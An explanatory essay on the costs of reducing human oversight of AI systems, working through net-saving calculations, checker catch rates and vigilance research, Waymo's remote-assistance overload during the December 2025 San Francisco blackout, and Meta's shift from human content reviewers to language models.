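# Hidden costs of cutting human oversight of AI

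## What a human check costs and what its removal can cost

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to review what the system produces and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. For example, a moderator looks at a post that software has marked for deletion, a radiologist reads a scan that a program has already scored, or a programmer reads code written by an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks by itself. Anyone who reviews an automated system's output before or soon after it takes effect is a *human checker*. Checkers cost wages and slow the work down, so an organisation that comes to trust its system will eventually ask whether it still needs them. The *gross saving* is the wages and time it stops spending on checks. Removing checks also creates costs, some of which appear in another department's budget or a year later. The *net saving* is what remains of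 the gross saving after subtracting all of these costs.

"Cutting oversight" can mean several changes. An organisation can drop the check altogether, so that output takes effect without anyone looking at it. It can keep its checkers but send them fewer items, such as a random sample or only the cases where the system reports low confidence. Or it can have one person, a *supervisor*, watch over many machines or streams of decisions and act on a few of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for the person's position: "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Even with fewer checkers or none, there will still be *exceptions*, which are cases that the system cannot settle, or settles wrongly, so that a person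 must deal with them.

### The net-saving calculation

The same sum applies to every version of the change:

*net saving = wages saved − errors no longer caught − extra work for remaining staff − delay to exceptions − added liability cost*

Liability cost here means the compensation, legal expense, fines and insurance that an organisation can expect from a given way of working. Delay is harder to estimate than it looks, since waiting times climb steeply once supervisors are nearly always busy. The errors term is the value of the checks themselves:

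*value of checks = number of items × error rate × catch rate × cost of an uncaught error*

The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that a human checker notices and corrects.

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a firm's software processes 100,000 invoices a year and the firm pays people $2 per invoice to check them. The software gets 1% of invoices wrong, the checkers catch 60% of those errors, and each error they miss costs $250. The checks cost $200,000 and prevent 600 errors worth $150,000, so removing them seems to save $50,000. But the software also cannot settle 2,000 invoices. The checkers used to sort these out in passing, and now other staff must do it at $15 per invoice. Delays to those invoices cost another $10,000, and the firm's insurer raises its premium by $15,000.

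| | 1% error rate | 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Errors no longer caught | −$150,000 | −$75,000 |
| Extra work: 2,000 exceptions at $15 | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Delay to exceptions | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Added insurance | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| **Net saving** | **−$5,000** | **$70,000** |

(The $250 has to leave out the staff time in the exceptions line, or the same hour of work counts twice.)

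So the same decision loses $5,000 with one version of the software and saves $70,000 with a better one. Much smaller differences than a halved error rate can also turn the loss into a saving. At 1% errors, the change breaks even if the catch rate is 58% instead of 60%, or if an uncaught error costs about $242 instead of $250, and few organisations know either number that precisely.

The hidden costs matter most within a fairly narrow range of error rates. If the firm compares only wages with errors, a check pays for itself when the error rate is above 1.33%, which is $2 divided by 60% of $250. Counting exceptions, delay and insurance lowers that threshold to about 0.97%. A firm whose error rate is between the two will see a saving on paper from removing the check but will lose money. Outside that range, the hidden costs don't change whether removal saves money.

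*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a general rule for the part of this comparison that weighs wages against errors. Suppose software reads a field on a document correctly with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and a reviewed field still has a chance *r* of being wrong. Accepting the field unseen costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper exactly when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. In the invoice example, *r* is 0.4% and *c*/*L* is 0.8%, so review would be cheaper only if the software were right less than 98.8% of the time. It is right 99% of the time, which is why removing review appears to save $50,000. No single confidence threshold suits every field, because a wrong bank account number costs far more than a misspelt street.

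Reducing the number of items checked can reduce the number of errors caught by a smaller proportion. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI drafts containing seeded errors. Checking every line took nine lookups. Each lookup was assumed to take three minutes and each missed error to lose ten hours, so full checking saved time only when more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. The model caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It picked the suspicious line about twice as often as chance would. On those figures, a single well-chosen lookup saves time once the error rate exceeds about 1.6%. Yet almost every review in the experiment checked either nothing or everything. The test used only 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups, and people may choose their lookups differently, but the results give some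 reason to consider partial checks as well as keeping or removing the full check.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the economic case for an AI tool depends on how much checking costs relative to producing the output. Comparing an extracted invoice total with the original takes seconds, so a tool can pay for itself even if people check everything. Checking a judgement, though, can cost nearly as much as making it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, goes further and argues that a person can verify a general-purpose AI system's analysis only by redoing it, so organisations get the promised productivity only to the extent that they relax oversight. That seems too strong for work where answers are hard to find and easy to confirm, but it fairly describes where the pressure to cut checks on analytical work comes from.

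### How many errors checkers catch

The 60% in the example is probably too high for some kinds of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests provided but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed most of the misses.

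With 39% in the invoice example, the checks are worth about $99,000, and removing them saves about $46,000 even after hidden costs. The financial case for removing checks is therefore strong when the checking is bad, and the saving can be real. In a 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people largely cannot do what such policies ask of them (summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). Where he is right, an agency that drops the check loses little beyond any legal cover it provided.

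But catch rates vary. In the coding study, the rate rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 on those where they missed it. An organisation therefore partly determines its catch rate by whom it hires and how long it lets them look. The study's participants were volunteers aged 19 to 35 in a laboratory, with no product to protect. Professionals with something at stake might do better, though they might also do worse after checking two hundred items in a day.

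How well people catch an AI's errors also depends on how the AI behaves. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worrying ten past intensive-care cases were, with and without an AI prediction. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, including on cases they found easy by themselves. A catch rate measured while the AI is working normally will therefore overstate how much checkers catch when it is badly wrong.

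Reviewers may also fail to correct an error after it has been noticed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the US food-benefit programme, varied how often reviewers corrected real errors that the AI had flagged. Reviews guided only by the AI brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors when 60% of these corrections succeeded, and 21 when all of them did. Failed corrections still took up review time.

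### Attention on a long watch

For most of a supervisor's shift nothing happens, a problem that a checker with a pile of invoices may not have. Research on this problem goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed on their screens, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a volume from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

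Mackworth built the Clock Test. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a pointer that moved around a plain white surface one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. Participants only had to report the skips. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell after the first thirty minutes and stayed low, but participants who took the break recovered completely. The National Academies chapter reports a fall of about 10% after half an hour and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. This decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch is called the *vigilance decrement*.

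The more effective remedies cost money. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that Mackworth could reduce or remove the effect with a break, an interruption or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. Reminding supervisors to stay alert is free, but limiting watches to half an hour requires more supervisors, which reduces the savings on wages. Keeping reviewers motivated can also cost more as the system's errors become rarer.

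The laboratory result may not carry over to skilled work, and the largest test so far went against it. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the readings that 360 experts made of mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. The experts' cancer detection did not fall over as many as 200 consecutive women without a twenty-minute break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Unlike Mackworth's participants, these readers set their own pace, took breaks when they liked and had to reach a decision on every image. The vigilance decrement probably applies more to someone watching a wall of feeds than to someone working through a queue of cases.

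The English figures also show that checkers sometimes overturn correct output, which the net-saving formula leaves out. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between those two recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Where false alarms are common, a check costs more than the checker's wages, and removing it saves more than a table like the one above would show.

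### Bainbridge's argument

The example assumes that each exception will keep costing $15, but there is an old argument that the cost will rise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about chemical plants and similar processes, describes designers who think human operators are unreliable and try to design them out of the system. These designers automate what they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails.

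Operators need practice to take over well, and automation removes that practice. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it oscillating around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Someone who has to step in suddenly also has minimal information about the plant's current state, whereas operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. And operators have to step in when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than average.

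Monitoring did not solve this problem. Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the half-hour limit, and added that a firm installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. She also noted a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later recruits would never acquire. She proposed a period of hands-on control in every shift or regular practice on a simulator, both of which take paid time. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene. In the invoice example, if lost practice doubled the cost of an exception to $30, the loss would grow from $5,000 to $35,000.

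*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same case about AI agents, but it is a position paper, and few studies have measured lost skill directly. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. A Polish study published in 2025 found that after doctors began using the software routinely, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as a signal from a single before-and-after comparison that could have other explanations.

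A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used the software. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more was 29.7% before and 30.0% after. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software.

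That is good news for a hospital that switches its software off, but less so for one that keeps it, because exceptions arise while the system is running, as in the Polish study. Neither study tests Bainbridge's full case, in which a supervisor has stopped doing the task altogether and has much more practice to lose. These doctors were still holding the instrument and looking at the screen themselves.

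### Costs that fall on someone else

So far the firm in the example has borne the $250 cost of an uncaught error, but such costs often fall on others. A *shifted cost* is a cost of the change that falls on someone other than the organisation that made the saving: a supplier who waits months for payment, or a patient who spends anxious weeks over a false alarm. Staff can bear it too. Tate and Yang, in *Like drinking from a firehose*, report that in organisations they spoke with, whoever drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and its reviewer 20%, and that AI drafting has reversed the proportions. These figures are practitioners' impressions, not measurements. The expert reviewers described burnout and high turnover, though the employer does pay to recruit replacements for those who leave.

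Suppose, still for illustration, that $100 of the $250 falls on the invoice firm and $150 on its suppliers and customers. The firm now loses only $60,000 from the 600 errors its checkers would have caught. After a further $55,000 for exceptions, delay and insurance, it is still $85,000 better off, while its suppliers and customers are $90,000 worse off. The combined loss is the same $5,000 as before, but the firm's accounts show only its own gain, so an honest manager reading them would cut the checks again. If a court or regulator later makes the firm compensate everyone in full, its $85,000 gain becomes a $5,000 loss, before legal fees.

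## Waymo's remote staff and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers. This saves a driver's wage in every car, but it also removes the person who watches the road and handles problems throughout a shift. A much smaller remote staff helps the cars when the software is unsure. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The cars sent more requests for help than the remote staff could promptly answer, and Waymos got in the way of fire crews and an ambulance.

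### How a car gets help

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their driverless vehicles use remote staff. He has published their replies as a collection. The first, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), covers a fleet of driverless trucks. Waymo's reply describes the work of remote staff most fully.

Suppose a Waymo comes up behind a lorry that is blocking its lane. The software sends a request for help, sometimes even when it could go ahead without it, and stays in control of the car while it waits. A dispatch system passes the request to an available agent trained for that kind of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around the lorry. The car's software checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can reject it. The agent then takes the next request, which may come from any other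 car. Waymo says that the exchange takes seconds on average, and that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the problem before the agent answers.

Waymo's remote agents don't drive the cars, though Tesla lets its remote staff do so as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo's agents handle only exceptions and wait for questions instead of watching screens, so the vigilance decrement should matter less for them. Companies still give up some working time because of tiredness. May Mobility, which runs a small driverless fleet, gives its remote staff 80 minutes of breaks in a shift of eight and a quarter hours.

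The companies differ on what a vehicle does if nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that license robotaxis, that a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent responds.

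### How many cars one person can support

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. About half the agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, so the total number of agents is probably nearer 300.

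The fleet has grown since then. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October and relayed a report that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car over time, because better software has already reduced the number of requests per mile.

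China's Ministry of Transport started with a much more cautious ratio. Its December 2023 guidelines let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety operators, but required at least one operator for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 operators, about fourteen times Waymo's number. The jobs differ somewhat, since a remote safety operator, unlike a Waymo agent, watches particular cars.

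Reports about Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, show how much a staffing ratio depends on which workers are counted. In November 2023, a month after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, The New York Times reported that the company had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Both statements can be true, because at that rate one agent who is never idle can serve 25 to 50 cars, and most of the 1.5 workers per vehicle were presumably doing something else.

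There is a simple formula for the number of machines one person can run, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich published in 2003. They called this number the fan-out:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a robot can work by itself before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. Suppose, for illustration, that a car runs for 59.5 minutes between requests and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. One agent can then support 120 cars, and 70 agents can support 8,400. If dark traffic lights make each car send a request after only two minutes, one agent can support 5 cars, and the same 70 agents can support 350.

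So no fixed ratio of staff to cars is safe in all conditions. Even the lower figure is too high, because the formula assumes that cars need help one at a time. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, later worked with a colleague on a version that includes the time robots spend waiting for attention, which lowers the fan-out further. After the blackout, she argued that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

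Outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes the refusals and treats the missing rate as a measure of how autonomous the cars really are. Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor guide to the software, which resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to Markey's use of the number. But a city planning for emergencies needs to know how many requests reach a person in the worst hour and how long each one takes, and Waymo's argument about raw counts gives no reason to withhold those figures.

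Markey's office also worried about latency, the signal delay between a car and an agent. It averaged roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that disclosed it. The cars in San Francisco waited for minutes, so delays that short could have contributed very little.

### The evening of 20 December

The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, Smart Cities Dive reported. The local utility, PG&E, blamed a fire at one of its substations. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars mostly handled the dark lights for the first few hours. Sometimes, though, the software sent a request for an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. The company had set up these confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*,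 and they had worked in smaller outages.

At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer while traffic built up around them. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. It announced the suspension a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025), and resumed service in most of the city the next day.

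San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

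An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters left at 5:32 for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit. A dispatcher who had called about that Waymo was still on hold at 5:53.

The backlog does not explain everything that went wrong. Firefighters first had to move a Waymo at about 2:20 pm, when they arrived at the PG&E substation, more than two hours before requests surged. SFMTA also concedes that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

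Some accounts overstate the number of cars involved because they count stops as cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waits in ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered Waymo's initial refusal to give any number at a hearing in January, where the company claimed confidentiality. Waymo published the count three weeks later.

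In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 63 or so, someone had to retrieve the car by hand, and SFCTA also reports at least 63 such retrievals. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car, but SFMTA counted at least four.

The length of the stops would be a better measure of the harm than their number. A car stopped for two minutes in a traffic jam makes little difference, but one stopped for forty can hold up a bus or an ambulance. Waymo has kept those durations confidential, and at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

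### Why waiting times climb so steeply

Requests for help do not arrive evenly. Two may come in the same second and then none for a minute. An agent with plenty of idle time deals with such a bunch before the next one arrives, but an agent who is nearly always busy has no slack to catch up in, so the next bunch joins a queue that has not yet cleared. *Utilisation* is the share of the agents' available time that requests take up. In the standard textbook model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait for a single agent is:

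*wait = average handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)*

For an agent working alone, the average wait equals the handling time at 50% utilisation and is 99 times as long at 99%. Waits are much shorter when the same agents work as a pool, because a request waits only when every agent is busy. The table assumes 30 seconds per request, and its last column applies the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing.

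| Utilisation | Average wait, one agent | Average wait, pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | practically none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | under 1 second |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | about 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | about 5 seconds |
| 99% | about 50 minutes | about 40 seconds |

Pooling allows 70 people to serve 3,000 cars, but it also means that waiting times give very little warning of overload. A manager who sees an average wait of five seconds might not guess that 6% more requests would overload the pool. Above 100% utilisation, the queue keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts, so there is no stable average wait.

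As an illustration, if each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can handle 120 an hour and 70 agents can handle 8,400. At 3,000 requests an hour, the agents are busy 36% of the time and almost no car has to wait. If a blackout then causes 800 cars to send nine extra requests each per hour, the total rises to 10,200 and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. A new request waits about 13 minutes after one hour of this and about 39 minutes after three. Even if demand then drops straight back to 3,000 an hour, the agents need another hour to clear the 5,400 queued requests.

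Pooling remote agents across the whole fleet works because cars normally need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. A blackout causes hundreds of cars to need help at once, and the resulting delay can spread to cities that still have power. If all requests share one queue, a car in Phoenix has to wait behind the cars in San Francisco.

The public figures suggest that Waymo's pool of agents struggled under a lighter load than the pool in this example could have handled. Waymo's cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals that day and asked for confirmation at only some of them. The example's agents could take on 5,400 extra requests an hour, so 7,000 spread over an afternoon and evening should not have overwhelmed them. Perhaps confirmations took much longer than 30 seconds, only some agents were trained to give them, or stuck cars kept sending new requests. A spokesperson also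 mentioned the outage's effect on "local connectivity" in a news report that LightSource reposted.

Another possible cause is how Waymo managed its queue of requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than a shortage of people would. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, took a similar view, calling the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. If they are right, hiring more agents would have helped less than the arithmetic suggests.

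### What the city paid

The net-saving formula includes delay to exceptions, and on 20 December much of that delay was a cost shifted from Waymo to others. Waymo lost some hours of fares. The city's dispatchers lost two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, which is trivial in wages, but they were also taking about 40% more emergency calls than average that day. Firefighters, who had 58% more calls than usual, spent time moving cars. Immobilised Waymos also blocked city buses or trams in at least seven places and delayed one by 41 minutes.

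Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the March hearing that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the companies. Nobody has quantified the subsidy. Its largest part may well be the 40 minutes the ambulance lost, and SFMTA does not say what happened to the patient.

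The hotline had failed in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025. City dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo therefore had half a year's notice that the line could fail under pressure.

### The school bus in Austin

The federal report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes an error that more staff would not have prevented. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in that situation, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a remote agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus. Five other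 vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed it, and nobody crashed.

In this case the software had acted correctly, and a remote agent overruled it. The investigation is still open, and the preliminary findings do not explain why the agent made the mistake.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The doubt seems justified for questions like the one in Austin. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist there, but when the software needs a person to supply a fact it can't establish itself, it has much less to check the answer against. Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. The lack of one seems an unlikely cause, since the agent was in Michigan and the staff without US licences work in the Philippines.

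Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after earlier incidents with school buses. But a Waymo passed another stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### What Waymo and the states changed

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars send to remote agents. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that Waymo can now mark a region as having lost power, so cars there no longer need to contact an agent about dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in such requests also sets off an internal alert so that managers can act sooner.

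Waymo dealt with the overloaded human check by dropping it in the conditions where it had caused the trouble. This may well be the right decision. Waymo says its cars handled the great majority of dark signals correctly, and a check that finds few errors while leaving cars stranded in intersections can easily do more harm than good. Figures on how often agents told cars that it was not safe to cross would settle the question, but Waymo has not published them.

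The experience of Motional, another robotaxi developer, gives some support to the idea that software can remove requests for remote help. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share has since fallen to about 6% as its cars learned to change lanes around them. These shares don't show how far the total number of interactions fell. New kinds of request also keep appearing as fleets expand. By August 2026 Waymo was putting cars in 15 US cities, where they kept running into situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). San Francisco also has to plan for earthquakes, which could block streets and cut communications as well as power. A software fix for dark traffic lights would be of limited use after one.

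Waymo has disclosed less about staffing. It said it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system to prioritize the most urgent problems. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city legislators who called the hearing, referred to commitments to expand staffing, but the company would not say when its capacity would grow. It also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published the number of agents on duty and the size of its fleet.

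A company can also take cars off the road when its remote staff are overloaded. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks its remote staff's workload in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the surge began. One of its managers said at the hearing that it had waited because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations first. In the illustrative example, an hour's delay adds 1,800 requests to the queue.

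New state rules give companies less discretion in these matters. California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, requires robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of areas that emergency services mark off electronically. Its main provisions apply from July 2026. Mahmood contrasted the 30-second response that state law requires with the 50 minutes he had heard about at the hearing. To meet a deadline that short, a company has to staff its hotline for its busiest hour instead of an average one. SFMTA wants the state to also require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city.

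Texas brought in its own rules in 2026, requiring licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis had blocked first responders there (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). Regulators can also impose costs much larger than the wages of a few agents. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after further incidents and called its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

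### Whether spare staff would be worth their wages

Keeping enough people on duty for a rare emergency may cost more than the emergency does. In the example, 85 agents could just keep pace with 10,200 requests an hour, and 90 would cut the average wait to about three seconds. Having 20 extra agents on duty every hour of the year takes 175,200 hours of work, which costs $4.4 million at an illustrative $25 an hour. If the extra agents prevented one evening like 20 December each year, Waymo would be paying about $2,700 for each stop of two minutes or more that they prevented, or about $70,000 for each car that no longer had to be retrieved. Most of those stops can't have done close to $2,700 of harm.

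The same sum looks small compared with what Waymo saves on drivers. At 400,000 rides a week, $4.4 million a year is about 21 cents a ride. Twenty more agents would be less than 1% of the drivers needed to put one in each of 3,000 cars. The extra staff would use up little of the gross saving, so the argument against hiring them has to be that something else works better, such as software that sends fewer requests or taking cars off the road earlier. Waymo could also train other employees to answer simple confirmations in an emergency, which would cost far less than keeping twenty people idle.

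Waymo's safety record is not a reason to avoid hiring more remote agents. The company reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. If that holds up, the benefit far outweighs the harm from one bad evening. But it comes from how the cars drive, so Waymo would keep it with 90 agents on duty instead of 70.

Spare staff might cost less per car as a company grows. A company in fifteen cities needs enough spare agents for the worst emergency in one of them, and can spread the cost of their wages across all fifteen. This assumes that two large cities don't lose power on the same evening.

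## Meta's replacement of content reviewers with AI

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing much of the work of its content reviewers to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Reviewers decide whether posts and advertisements break Meta's rules, and reconsider some of those decisions when users appeal. A stuck Waymo requests help by itself, but when Meta's software wrongly deletes a post, the company usually finds out only if the user appeals.

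Meta says the language models make fewer mistakes than the people they replace, and its published error rates have improved. But some employees and users say it has become much harder for a user whose account was removed by mistake to get someone to restore it.

### How Meta removes and restores a post

Programs called classifiers scan posts and leave them up, remove them or send them to a person, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions. Users can also report posts. A removal can count against the user's account, and Meta can restrict or disable accounts with repeated violations. These violations can pile up quickly because the software works so fast. Users can then appeal, traditionally to a human reviewer.

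One of the board's first cases concerned an Instagram post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allow this for raising awareness of breast cancer, but a classifier trained to find nudity removed the post anyway, even though it had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved the software to better recognise such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. This gave Meta a partial check where it knew its software was weak, and a few thousand extra reviews a month is very little work for a company of its size.

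Meta also trained its language models partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). If software takes over the appeals, there will be fewer new human decisions to train on, while slang and company policies keep changing. Mike Pappas, who runs the moderation company Modulate, gave the example of people having to point out that "purple" is now a racial slur. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automated plants.

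### The switch to language models

As recently as January 2025, Meta promised less automation. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes. Meta kept automatic scanning for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud. It also began making modest use of language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they were harmless.

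Within months, Meta wrote that language models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) set out a plan to need less human review over the next few years and to keep people for the most sensitive and difficult cases.

Meta (2026) announced the wider change in March 2026, saying it would deploy the new systems once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, whose staff Meta had paid to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still play a "key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

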